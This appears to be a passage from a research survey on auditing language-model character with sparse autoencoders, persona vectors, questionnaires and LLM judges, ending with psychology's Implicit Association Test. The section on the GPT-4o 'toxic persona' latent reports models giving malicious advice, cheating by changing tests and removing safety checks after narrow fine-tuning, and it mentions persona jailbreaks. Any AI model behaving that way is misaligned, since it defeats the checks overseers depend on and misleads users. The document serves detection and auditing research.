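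Suppose an SAE has three latents and receives the activation (3, 1). The encoder's directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), its offsets are all −0.5, and σ replaces negative numbers with 0. The encoder computes 2.5, 0.5 and −3.5 before applying σ, so z is (2.5, 0.5, 0). If the decoder uses the same directions and an offset of (0.5, 0.5), it returns 2.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) + (0.5, 0.5) = (3, 1), which matches the original activation exactly, though real SAEs don't rebuild activations perfectly.

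If the first latent represents sycophancy, this activation's sycophancy score is 2.5. An auditor can score a whole reply by averaging the latent's activity over its tokens. Projecting the same activation onto (1, 0) would give a similar score of 3, but the two methods differ for weak signals, such as the activation (0.4, 1), where the projection is 0.4 and the latent stays at 0. A latent therefore has a natural zero, unlike a projection. A score of zero still doesn't prove that the trait is absent, because some SAEs keep only a fixed number of the most active latents for each token, so a latent can drop out when others are stronger.

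### The "toxic persona" latent in GPT-4o

The best-known use of an SAE to study a model's character is OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that follows narrow training. Betley and colleagues had discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and the model gave malicious replies to unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect with incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

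To find out what had changed inside the model, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base version, with 64 latents active for each token. They then narrowed down the latents in four steps:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that might bring out misalignment, and measured how much each latent's average activity had increased.
2. They kept the 1,000 latents with the largest increases, averaged over nine misaligned models.
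3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these latents and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
4. They adjusted the strength for each of the 40 so that at most 10 percent of replies were incoherent, and selected the ten latents with the strongest effect.

The most effective latent had the tenth-largest increase in activity. In ordinary documents, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats, on offensive passages and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. It responded especially to jailbreaks that told the model to adopt a persona, and separated these from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.96. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" latent. Steering GPT-4o toward it made the model reply like a comically evil character, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment.

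Fine-tuning may activate this latent because the persona makes bad advice easier to predict. Steering the original model toward the latent made the incorrect answers in the training data more probable and, in almost every field, made the correct answers less probable. The persona is also associated with many other harmful behaviours, which would explain why a model trained on bad car advice talks about bank robbery.

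The increase in the latent's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. For the best latents, activity on a single question was enough to classify a model accurately. The researchers had found the latent by looking at nine of the same misaligned models, so this wasn't an independent test. Vetter and colleagues have since replicated the study in four models.

The toxic persona latent was not very active in some other models that gave misaligned replies. Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned these models on text written by people, and the models' replies were often garbled as well as harmful. The researchers think this is probably a different effect from emergent misalignment, but an auditor who watched only that latent could have missed it.

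### How early is the warning?

Wang and colleagues suggest that SAEs could give early warning of misalignment. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on mixtures of correct and incorrect examples. The toxic persona latent became substantially more active when only 5 percent of the examples were incorrect, although those models still scored 0 percent on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the examples were incorrect for health advice, and 75 percent for code.

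In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on examples of cheating at programming tasks, such as changing the tests that check the code. The resulting model also scored 0 percent for misalignment, yet the latent was more active than in a version trained on honest solutions. In further tests, the cheating model was more likely to answer confidently when it lacked the tools needed to find the answer, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task.

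These results show that the latent can respond to a smaller amount of bad data than it takes to make a model fail a behavioural test. They don't show that it gives a warning earlier in a training run, because the mixture experiment compared separate models after training. The researchers also knew in advance which latent to watch.

Wang and colleagues checked whether they could have found the toxic persona latent without a test for misalignment, by ranking latents by how much their activity rose on the training examples. It came 58th out of 2.1 million, and three latents for sarcasm came 45th, 47th and 73rd. Someone inspecting the top 100 would have found all four, but would still need a way to measure misalignment to confirm that the latents cause it. Wang and colleagues add that their case was fairly easy because a judge could readily detect the behaviour and the fine-tuning was brief.

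A contrastive direction can also work once the behaviour is known. Wang and colleagues describe a study in which Soligo and colleagues computed such a direction by subtracting the average activation for aligned replies from the average for misaligned ones. Steering with it made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned.

### One direction or several latents

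A single score for evil can hide differences between models. When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o toward the toxic persona latent, it recommended more illegal acts but didn't make more factual errors. Steering it toward a latent for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice tended to activate latents for sarcasm and to give more absurd replies, while those trained on subtly wrong advice activated a latent for understatement. No model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern produced by steering toward any single latent.

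Researchers can also compare a persona vector with an SAE's latents to see what the vector contains. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does this with a crosscoder, a variant of an SAE that learns one set of features for two models. Of all the persona vectors, sycophancy had the closest match to a single feature, with a cosine similarity of 0.380. That is far above what unrelated directions would give, but the feature accounts for only 0.38², or about 14 percent, of the vector's squared length.

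The evil vector resembled separate features for violence, manipulation and adversarial prompting. The evil and hallucination vectors both resembled a feature for elaborate, dramatic prose, which the paper suggests may represent role-play. If so, a persona vector built from instructions to act evil may partly measure theatrical writing, and a malicious model with a plain style would score too low. An auditor could test this by checking whether harmless but melodramatic text scores high.

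A trait can be split into types without an SAE. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted evil replies into four types described by the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, attacks in response to a challenge, harm in the name of an ideal, and cruelty for pleasure. The second and third types were rare, so a vector built from these evil replies could miss a model that justifies harm on moral grounds.

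*Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) proposes describing a sycophancy vector as a combination of contrastive directions for traits such as extraversion and agreeableness. Its first results are only cosine similarities between these directions. Both approaches need a list of components in advance, while an SAE does not.

### Labels that mislead

Latents have no names when training ends, so researchers commonly label one by giving a language model the passages on which it is most active and asking for a description. For example, Neuronpedia, a website that publishes latents for open models, lists a latent in Gemma-2B-IT that GPT-3.5-turbo labeled "words related to safety and security". That label describes vocabulary, so an auditor who took the latent for a sign of a cautious character could end up measuring how often a conversation mentions locks and passwords.

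This risk applies to studies that choose latents by their labels. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) selected sycophancy latents in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models from their text descriptions, then tracked them as the models reasoned. Its results depend on those descriptions being right. Searching by label can also miss relevant latents. Two of the ten latents that most strongly caused misalignment in GPT-4o are labelled "misc. fiction/narration" and "first person narrative", which don't suggest malice.

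Individual tokens are not always a good guide to a latent's meaning. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) found that some personality latents were active at conjunctions, commas and full stops, perhaps because a trait is expressed over a whole passage rather than in single words. Wang and colleagues based the name "toxic persona" on documents, chats, jailbreaks, steered replies and the words that the latent's direction promotes, such as "killing" and "executions". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained models to describe activations directly in words.

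Persona vectors can have misleading names too, like the "consistent" vector that measures conventional advice. But an auditor can see what a persona vector contrasts by reading the instructions used to create it, whereas they have to infer a latent's meaning from examples.

### Choosing latents with contrastive prompts

Some researchers choose latents using contrastive examples, which avoids relying on labels. Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, did this for the Big Five in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using a public SAE for layer 19 with 32,768 latents. For each trait, they averaged the activations for prompts that call for a high level and for prompts that call for a low level, encoded both averages, and ranked the latents by the difference. They then steered the model toward latents associated with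 the trait and away from those associated with its opposite.

Encoding the average activation can miss latents that respond strongly to only a few examples. In the three-latent example, suppose two activations have 0 and 0.8 as their first number. Their average, 0.4, is too low to activate the first latent, although the second activation alone would raise it to 0.3. Encoding each activation before averaging would avoid this.

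To test the steering, Courtis and Hu had LLM judges and people compare steered journal entries with ordinary ones and pick the entry that showed more of the trait. They counted a result as correct if the evaluators picked the steered entry more than 80 percent of the time.

| Trait | Correct, LLM judges | Correct, people |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 94% | 98% |
| Neuroticism | 92% | 95% |
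| Agreeableness | 78% | 58% |
| Extraversion | 74% | 65% |
| Openness | 50% | 30% |

Openness gave poor results on another measure. Steering away from it made the text more similar to reference examples of openness than steering toward it did. The model may already be so open that steering can't make it much more open, or the method may have chosen the wrong latents.

The number of latents that worked best also differed by trait. It was 13 for extraversion and 39 for conscientiousness. For openness it was 25 on the positive side alone, the upper limit of the initial search, so the best number could be higher. Courtis and Hu suggest that the model represents extraversion more compactly. The counts probably also depend on the SAE, since a larger dictionary can divide one concept among more latents.

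### Accuracy and cost side by side

Courtis and Hu didn't compare their steering with the plain contrastive direction they had also computed. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* compared an SAE-based method with contrastive activation addition, which steers with the average difference in activations between opposite examples. The SAE-based vectors could move most of the Big Five traits in either direction and had almost no effect on the model's general performance. The contrastive vectors worked in both directions for agreeableness and openness but in only one direction for extraversion and conscientiousness, and they left the model unable to answer about 20 percent of the questions.

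Those results favour SAEs for steering, but Wang and colleagues describe earlier comparisons as mixed. They also cite newer work suggesting that SAEs can compete with supervised methods if researchers choose the latents better. These findings don't settle which method reads a trait more accurately, since the best direction for steering often isn't the best one for reading.

The evidence on reading is less favourable to SAEs. A study listed by MATS, a research programme for people entering AI safety, trained classifiers on SAE latents and got similar results with simple methods that don't use an SAE. The study covers classification in general, not character traits, and SAEs may still be useful for other tasks. But an auditor who already has labelled examples of sycophancy has no strong reason to expect a latent to score better than a direction fitted to those examples.

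An SAE also takes much more data and compute to build than a persona vector. OpenAI trained its SAE on 136 billion tokens, whereas Karny and colleagues needed 400 replies for a persona vector. Even the SAE that Courtis and Hu used has about 268 million weights (4,096 × 32,768 for the encoder and the same for the decoder). Once trained, though, one SAE can provide readouts for many traits, while each new persona vector needs its own prompts and judge ratings.

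For some open models, published SAEs save an auditor most of the work, but the auditor must use the layers the publisher chose, which may not be the best ones for the trait. An SAE may also fit a model less well after the model is trained further. OpenAI's SAE still worked on fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, but Wang and colleagues warn that longer fine-tuning could require other tools, such as crosscoders.

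### Single neurons

Neurons may offer some of the same benefits without any extra training. Each transformer layer contains a block called an MLP, which processes each token position separately. Each neuron in the MLP computes a number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. As with an SAE latent, the number can serve as a score and the vector can be used for steering. Researchers turned to SAEs partly because many neurons are active on several unrelated kinds of text.

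Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that this objection is weaker than it seems. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automated description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention John. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

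They interpreted these contributions with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. According to Barez and colleagues, it estimates how strongly an activation will promote a given token in the model's later output. It works best in a limited range of layers and mostly handles one token at a time, so it may be less informative about traits that no single word expresses.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used neurons as detectors and steering vectors in open-weight models. An AI agent or a similarity search picked the neurons based on the passages that activate them, their automated descriptions and their J-lens results. The neurons steered the models about as well as trained methods. They generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also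 helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Most of the model's neurons had a single dominant function, and a judge given a short description of a neuron could predict with 95 percent accuracy whether it would be active on a passage. The comparison passages were random, which makes the task easier than distinguishing a neuron's topic from closely related ones. This matters to an auditor because a sycophancy neuron would have to respond to sycophancy but not to ordinary politeness.

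## How far do internal readouts, questionnaires and judged behaviour agree?

An auditor who measures sycophancy in all three ways may find that the scores rise and fall together. The methods might then be measuring sycophancy, or they might all be picking up general friendliness. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed distinguishing such cases by measuring several traits with several methods and correlating every score with every other. Published results for language models cover only some of these correlations. The methods often agree strongly when researchers use prompts to create large differences in a trait, but otherwise agreement is usually weak or moderate.

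### The multitrait-multimethod table

Here is a small table of this kind for two traits, with invented correlations:

| | Sycophancy, questionnaire | Malice, questionnaire | Sycophancy, readout | Malice, readout | Sycophancy, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malice, questionnaire | 0.7 | | | | |
| Sycophancy, readout | 0.2 | 0.2 | | | |
| Malice, readout | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | | |
| Sycophancy, judged | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | |
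| Malice, judged | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) summarises the two main tests. Scores for the same trait from different methods should correlate (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly than scores for different traits (discriminant validity). In the example, the readout and the judge pass both tests, because their scores correlate at 0.6 for sycophancy and 0.5 for malice, while one method's sycophancy score and the other's malice score correlate at only 0.1 or 0.2. The questionnaire fails because its two scores correlate at 0.7 with each other but at no more than 0.2 with any score from the other methods, as they would if the model's answers mainly reflected how favourably it describes itself.

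With three traits, the table would have 36 correlations: nine between different methods measuring the same trait, nine between different traits measured by the same method, and 18 in which both trait and method differ.

Low correlations between different traits mean little unless the two methods' scores for the same trait agree. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* compared two automatic ways of drawing a psychological profile from text. Scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average, and correlations between different traits were similarly low. The paper takes the low correlations between different traits as a sign that neither method systematically confuses traits, but random scores would produce the same pattern.

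The methods also have to be substantially different. *Vibe Check* (2025) used prompts that set all of the Big Five at once, then compared a model's scores on two questionnaires, the BFI-44 and the shorter Mini-IPIP. On average, the correlation for matching traits was 0.92 higher than the correlation for non-matching ones. The agreement is strong, but both questionnaires consist of self-ratings, so a model that describes itself inaccurately could do so on both. Campbell and Fiske regarded agreement between similar methods as evidence of reliability and looked for validity in agreement between very different ones. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026), which validates activation directions for occupational roles, cites their paper.

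### Prompted differences and ordinary ones

A correlation depends on how much the trait varies among the replies or models being compared. Suppose a readout and a judge both measure a trait with independent random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. If the trait itself has a standard deviation of σ, the two scores correlate at

r = σ² / (σ² + 1)

If the auditor tells the model to flatter in some conversations and to be blunt in others, σ might be 3, which gives a correlation of 9/10 = 0.90. Across ordinary conversations with the same model, σ might be 0.5, which gives a correlation of only 0.25/1.25 = 0.20, even though the two methods are just as accurate. An auditor who wants to catch the occasional sycophantic reply in normal use needs the second figure, but most studies report something closer to the first.

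Prompting can easily produce differences this large. In an early version of their study, Martorell and Bianchi found that texts for opposite ends of a state, such as happy and sad, lay 1.7 to 3.6 standard deviations apart along the corresponding direction.

Agreement between questionnaires and behaviour can also come from the prompt. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) tests models that play a user with an assigned persona. When the prompt conveyed the persona only through raw dialogue from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the simulated users' behaviour correlated with their self-reports at 0.74 to 0.88, depending on the model. The correlations fell steadily as the prompt gave less explicit information about the persona. A stricter statistic, which also requires the two scores to match in level, gave lower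 values. But a persona prompt doesn't guarantee agreement. Han and colleagues used one to change self-reported agreeableness, and it barely affected sycophancy.

### Projections and judged replies

Karny and colleagues tested their persona vectors with prompts that requested different levels of each trait. Expressed as a correlation, the agreement between the requested level and the projection onto the vector was about 0.85 to 0.95 for five traits, 0.75 for sycophancy and 0.58 for hallucination. They suggest that hallucination did worst because it is hard to elicit consistently. They used the same prompts to choose the layer, so the fit would probably be slightly worse on new ones.

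These figures measure how well a projection recovers what a prompt specifies, not what the model then writes. The scores also varied with things unrelated to character. Short prompts gave more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, and scores were stable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences.

The test also didn't check whether each vector measures only its own trait. Each set of prompts requested one trait, and Karny and colleagues projected it only onto the vector for that trait. Projecting the empathy prompts onto the sycophancy vector would have shown whether asking for a more caring chatbot also raises its sycophancy score.

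Their experiment with 80 people could supply the missing comparison with behaviour. The researchers stored each participant's prompt, its projections and a conversation of up to ten minutes with the resulting chatbot. A judge could rate those conversations for each trait, and the researchers could correlate the ratings with the projections. All the participants were designing a companion for emotional support, so their chatbots probably differed less than Claude's five levels did, which would probably lower the correlations.

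Other studies compare readouts with behaviour, mostly for one tendency at a time. Lu and colleagues found only moderate correlations between distance from the usual assistant character and harmful replies. Baez and colleagues detected sycophancy accurately with probes, but they had fitted those probes to labelled examples of sycophancy, so a persona vector may be less accurate.

Errors by the judge limit how closely any readout can agree with its scores. Geng and colleagues consider an LLM judge's fine-grained numerical scores unreliable, so they used their judge only to sort replies into three groups. Even then, about a fifth of its selections were wrong according to human labels (precision 0.79). If random error makes up 40 percent of the variation in a judge's scores, a perfect readout would correlate with them at only √0.6, or about 0.77.

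Judges appear more accurate when the replies differ a lot. *PERSONA* checked its judge, GPT-4.1-mini, against human experts on 200 answers that covered the whole range of trait expression. A second judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the experts about as well. Neither result shows how accurately a judge ranks ordinary replies that differ only slightly.

### PVNI and the questionnaires

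Ma and colleagues compared a readout with questionnaires and a judge on the same models. Their method, Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation (PVNI), places neutral replies between two judged extremes. If the extremes score 10 and 90 and the neutral replies lie a fraction c = 0.4 of the way from the lower to the higher, the PVNI score is 10 + 0.4 × (90 − 10) = 42.

The other methods were two Big Five questionnaires, the IPIP-BFFM-50 and the IPIP-NEO-120, and a judge's ratings of answers to open-ended questions. Ma and colleagues ran each method with ten sets of prompts, which were rewordings of the same items for the questionnaires and different questions about the same trait for the judge and PVNI. In each cell below, the first score is for Llama-3-8B and the second is for Qwen-2.5-7B.

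| Trait | IPIP-BFFM-50 | IPIP-NEO-120 | Judge | PVNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 72.5 / 82.5 | 86.0 / 87.5 | 96.2 / 82.5 | 94.1 / 83.6 |
| Conscientiousness | 62.5 / 60.0 | 77.7 / 72.9 | 97.7 / 90.5 | 86.6 / 87.6 |
| Extraversion | 57.5 / 47.5 | 74.0 / 66.7 | 39.3 / 58.8 | 51.0 / 42.9 |
| Agreeableness | 77.5 / 75.0 | 85.4 / 88.5 | 95.3 / 93.3 | 95.8 / 93.4 |
| Neuroticism | 42.5 / 45.0 | 30.6 / 38.5 | 12.1 / 28.8 | 32.1 / 36.5 |
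| Standard deviations across prompt sets | 5.1 to 18.1 | 2.2 to 12.8 | 0.5 to 15.3 | 0.4 to 2.5 |

PVNI is the steadiest method for every trait, but the methods often give very different averages. Llama's neuroticism score is 42.5 or 30.6 on the two questionnaires, 12.1 from the judge and 32.1 from PVNI. Different averages alone wouldn't be a serious problem, because the questionnaires and the judge use different units. But the methods should still agree on which model has more of a trait, and all four do so only for neuroticism. The judge rates Qwen as much more extraverted than Llama, while PVNI and both questionnaires rate Llama higher. On openness, the questionnaires rate Qwen higher, while PVNI and the judge rate Llama higher. Some of the gaps are small, and two models are too few to calculate a meaningful correlation.

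Agreement looks much better if one compares the five traits within a model. For instance, every method ranks neuroticism lowest, but this is true of both models, so one learns little about either from it. Across the five traits, Qwen's IPIP-NEO-120 scores correlate at 0.85 with its own PVNI scores and at 0.94 with Llama's. An auditor who had mixed up the two models' PVNI results would therefore have seen better agreement. The researchers calculated the correlations for simulated users separately for each persona, so these may also partly reflect a shared profile.

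### Why a steady score can still be wrong

PVNI is steady partly because of its formula. If a new set of questions shifts the activations of the positive, negative and neutral replies by the same amount, c doesn't change. Limiting c to between 0 and 1 removes more variation. The score also always falls between the judge's two ratings. If a model is so agreeable that the judge gives 85 to the replies meant to be disagreeable and 95 to the agreeable ones, the score will stay between 85 and 95 whatever the activations are.

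Cancelling irrelevant shifts is useful, but a method that gave every model a score of 50 would have no spread at all.

The spread is more informative when compared with the difference between models. For neuroticism, PVNI's standard deviations are about a third of the judge's, yet the judge separates the two models slightly better, by 5.6 standard deviations against PVNI's 4.4. For extraversion, PVNI separates them better, by 4.1 standard deviations against 1.7, but ranks them in the opposite order from the judge. A method whose scores vary less may therefore not be more accurate.

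The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, sets PVNI's end points, so the similarity between the last two columns of the table is weak evidence of convergence. The differences between them are more informative. PVNI assumes that judged behaviour rises in a straight line as activations move from one extreme to the other, but in *PERSONA*, steering with the nervousness vector raised the judge's scores slowly at first and then steeply. If neuroticism in Llama-3-8B follows a similar curve, a straight line would overestimate a low score, which could explain why PVNI gives 32.1 where the judge gives 12.1. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can bias the absolute values, and they base their main claim on the smaller variation.

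Frising and Balcells instead fitted a direction to questionnaire scores, using the answers Llama 3.3 70B gave while playing fictional characters. The resulting readout agrees with the questionnaire on those characters because it was fitted to them, so a fair test would need other characters or, better still, the answers a model gives as itself.

### Ratings and readouts of the same state

The most direct comparisons of self-reports with activations concern passing states, such as happiness, rather than lasting traits. Martorell and Bianchi generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models, which had 1 to 27 billion weights. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user. Sixty of the topics were everyday ones, like planning a move on a tight budget. The researchers wrote the other 40 to bring out a particular state, for example with a story about another rejected job application.

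After every reply, the model was asked, in a copy of the conversation, to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was from 0 to 9. The original conversation continued without the question, so earlier ratings could not influence later ones. The most probable digit often stayed the same from turn to turn, so each rating was calculated as the average of the digits, weighted by their probabilities.

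They also read the state from the activations before the question and again at the token where the answer begins. Asking the question itself shifted the readout. The ratings were only weakly related to the state before the question, and much more strongly to the state after it. Even after the question, the correlations, averaged over the eight models, were modest:

| State | Expected rating | Most probable digit |
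|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Interest | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Focus | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Impulsivity | 0.10 | 0.07 |

An auditor who sees only the digit therefore loses some of an already weak signal. The figures may also be too high, because the model's activations probably represent, to some extent, the number it is about to write. The readout may therefore partly measure the answer instead of the state the answer describes.

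The ratings also failed the test of discrimination, because they were related to the readouts for other states as strongly as to the readout for their own. A happiness rating was no better a measure of happiness than of interest, focus or impulsivity. It also made little difference whether the question was about the model or the user. Steering along the directions changed the ratings, so the ratings depend on the activations, but not on one specific state. In larger models, the ratings were no more specific and no more strongly linked to the state before the question.

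Correlations were higher in an earlier version of the study, which used only Llama-3.2-3B and 40 conversations. Ratings correlated with readouts from before the question at 0.40 to 0.76. Martorell and Bianchi later added models and conversations and changed the formula for the directions, and any of these changes could have lowered the correlations. A strong correlation in one small model does not establish that self-reports track activations in general.

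A much larger model gave similar results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes automated interviews in which another model asked Mythos 5 about its circumstances, including whether it valued being able to end a conversation. Mythos 5 rated its sentiment from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive). Anthropic compared these ratings with readings along 57 emotion directions, taken on the turn where Mythos 5 gave its rating.

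The strongest correlations were 0.40 for "refreshed" and −0.37 for "exasperated". Both have the expected sign, but even the stronger one accounts for only 16 percent of the variation in the ratings. They are also the strongest of 57, so a direction an auditor picked in advance would probably agree less well with the ratings. Anthropic looked at the interviews where ratings and readouts differed most and found no clear pattern.

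Self-reports can miss even a state that researchers have created. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes experiments that injected a representation of pain into a model's activations. The model behaved differently, and the state was still readable where the model formed its answer. The model could be trained to name the state perfectly, but without that training, no way of asking produced more reports of pain than matched controls, except for one excess of 2.2 percentage points. The readout and behaviour therefore agreed with each other but not with the self-report.

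### The missing cells

These results cover the three pairs of methods unevenly:

| Pair of methods | Differences created by prompts | Differences without trait or persona prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Readout and judged behaviour | 0.39 to 0.52 for distance from the assistant character and harmful replies | AUC of 0.91 and 0.98 for sycophancy, in staged conversations; no figures for persona vectors in everyday use |
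| Readout and questionnaire | No figures for directions built independently of the questionnaire | Up to about 0.4 for passing states; for lasting traits, only PVNI's comparison of a few models |
| Questionnaire and judged behaviour | 0.74 to 0.88 for simulated users, but little effect on behaviour in Han and colleagues' tests | 0.09 across the 25 models that Contreras tested |

The largest gap is the missing comparison between traits: none of these studies reports whether a persona vector for sycophancy predicts judged sycophancy better than it predicts judged warmth or agreeableness. Without that comparison, even a high correlation between projections onto the vector and a judge's sycophancy scores could come from a general impression of niceness.

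Studies that compare models would also need to include many more of them. With 25 models, a correlation of 0.3 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.6, so it could reflect no relationship or a fairly strong one. Collecting many conversations with a single model is much easier, but they show only whether a readout can find that model's more sycophantic replies, not whether it can tell which of two models is more sycophantic.

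## What does psychology's experience with implicit and explicit measures suggest?

Psychologists have long compared the same kinds of evidence in people. They can ask people about their attitudes, watch how they act, or use a test that infers their attitudes without asking. The best-known such test is the Implicit Association Test (IAT). Expert witnesses have cited it in court while psychologists still disagreed about whether it predicts behaviour. That dispute is a warning for anyone who reads a model's traits from its activations.

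### A test that doesn't ask

A questionnaire can miss an attitude, such as dislike of an ethnic group, because people are unwilling to admit it or unaware of it. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, proposed timing a sorting task instead. Words appear on a screen one at a time, and the person sorts each one by pressing a left or right key as fast as possible. Someone who associates flowers with pleasant things should sort faster when flowers and pleasant words share a key than when insects and pleasant words do. Psychologists call such a test an implicit measure and a questionnaire an explicit one.

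The original test had five steps. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, describe the seven-block version that became standard. For flowers and insects, it would look like this:

| Block | Words to sort | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Flowers | Insects |
| 2 | 20 | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
| 3 | 20 | Flowers and pleasant | Insects and unpleasant |
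| 4 | 40 | Flowers and pleasant | Insects and unpleasant |
| 5 | 20 | Insects | Flowers |
| 6 | 20 | Insects and pleasant | Flowers and unpleasant |
| 7 | 40 | Insects and pleasant | Flowers and unpleasant |

Half of the participants get the insect–pleasant pairing first, because people tend to be faster at whichever pairing comes first.

The result is a D score, which compares blocks 3 and 4 with blocks 6 and 7:

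D = ½ × [(M₆ − M₃)/S₃₆ + (M₇ − M₄)/S₄₇]

M is the average response time in a block, and S is the standard deviation of all the response times in the two blocks together. A wrong answer counts as taking 600 milliseconds longer than the block's average correct answer. Suppose someone averages 780 milliseconds in block 3 and 900 in block 6, with a standard deviation of 300 across the two blocks. In blocks 4 and 7, they average 700 and 850, with a standard deviation of 250. D is then ½ × (120/300 + 150/250) = 0.5, which indicates a preference for flowers.

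Dividing by the standard deviation removes the confounding effect of response speed. A person who takes twice as long over every word has twice the difference in milliseconds but the same D score. Under an older scoring method, slow responders appeared to have stronger attitudes. Cai, Sriram and colleagues reanalysed a study with this problem in *The Implicit Association Test's D Measure Can Minimize a Cognitive Skill Confound*, and the link with speed disappeared when they used D. Reply length can distort a projection onto a trait direction much as response speed distorted the older scores.

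### A hidden preference or a confound?

In one of the first IAT experiments, 26 White American students sorted pleasant and unpleasant words together with first names typical of Black or White Americans. On one questionnaire, 19 of them expressed no racial preference or a preference for Black people. Yet 18 of those 19 sorted faster when White names shared a key with pleasant words than when Black names did.

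The test did not necessarily reveal what the students really thought. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz acknowledged that the result might have arisen because the students knew the Black names less well and people tend to like what is familiar. An association also differs from an opinion. According to the website that later offered the test to the public, many people who show an automatic preference for White faces are not prejudiced in the usual sense, partly because they try to keep the preference from affecting what they do.

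The same caution applies to activations. A score that is hard to fake avoids one source of error but can still be wrong. A model's activations may lie far along a malice direction because the model is describing malice, just as a person may have learned an association without endorsing it.

Another early result suggested that the IAT partly measured something about the test itself. Students took one IAT on flowers and insects and another on musical instruments and weapons. Their scores on the two unrelated IATs correlated at 0.58, while their IAT scores and questionnaire answers on the same topic correlated at only 0.19. This is a poor result by Campbell and Fiske's standards, though it may partly reflect how little people differ on these topics, since nearly everyone prefers flowers to insects.

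Later studies had better results. Lane, Banaji and colleagues (2007), in another part of *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, describe one in which German participants took IATs about Turks and about Asians. Each IAT correlated only with self-reported attitudes toward the same group. There is still no similar evidence that each persona vector correlates only with self-reports of the same trait.

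### Why agreement with self-reports was low

Hofmann, Gawronski and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis on the Correlation Between the Implicit Association Test*, pooled 126 studies and found an average correlation of 0.24 between the test and questionnaires. They considered several reasons why the correlation might be low. People may shade their answers, lack insight into their attitudes, or recall different information when they fill in a questionnaire. The two methods may also differ too much, or measure unrelated things. Correlations were higher when people answered the questionnaire spontaneously and when the two measures covered more similar content, so the measures are unlikely to be completely independent.

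Agreement between implicit and explicit measures also depends heavily on the topic. In Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji's web data, correlations using the D score ranged from 0.17 for attitudes toward age to 0.79 for attitudes toward the candidates in the 2000 US presidential election. A single average would not show this variation. The correlations for language models in the previous section also vary widely by trait and method.

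Some of the disagreement comes from unreliable tests. When people took the same or a similar IAT twice, their scores correlated at 0.50 on average in the studies that Lane and colleagues collected, with a range from 0.25 to 0.69. A sneeze or a car horn can change a response time. Random error lowers a correlation as follows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

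If the true correlation is 0.40 and the reliabilities are 0.50 and 0.80, the observed correlation is 0.40 × √(0.50 × 0.80) = 0.25. Measurement error probably also explains why Lane and colleagues give the average correlation in Hofmann's meta-analysis as 0.19 instead of 0.24. Both kinds of test typically have an internal consistency of around 0.8, and 0.19/0.8 is 0.24.

Defenders of the IAT also blame measurement error for its weak agreement with other implicit tests. One of these tests shows a Black or White face before each word and measures how the face affects how quickly people judge the word. In one study, scores from two halves of this test correlated at only 0.04, so the test could hardly have correlated with any other. In another study, three implicit tests of racial attitudes correlated at 0.53 to 0.77 once the analysis accounted for measurement error.

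When a questionnaire and a readout disagree, an auditor should therefore measure how consistent each one's own results are. For a readout, this means comparing results from different conversations that should bring out the same trait, not running the same text twice.

### Does the test predict behaviour?

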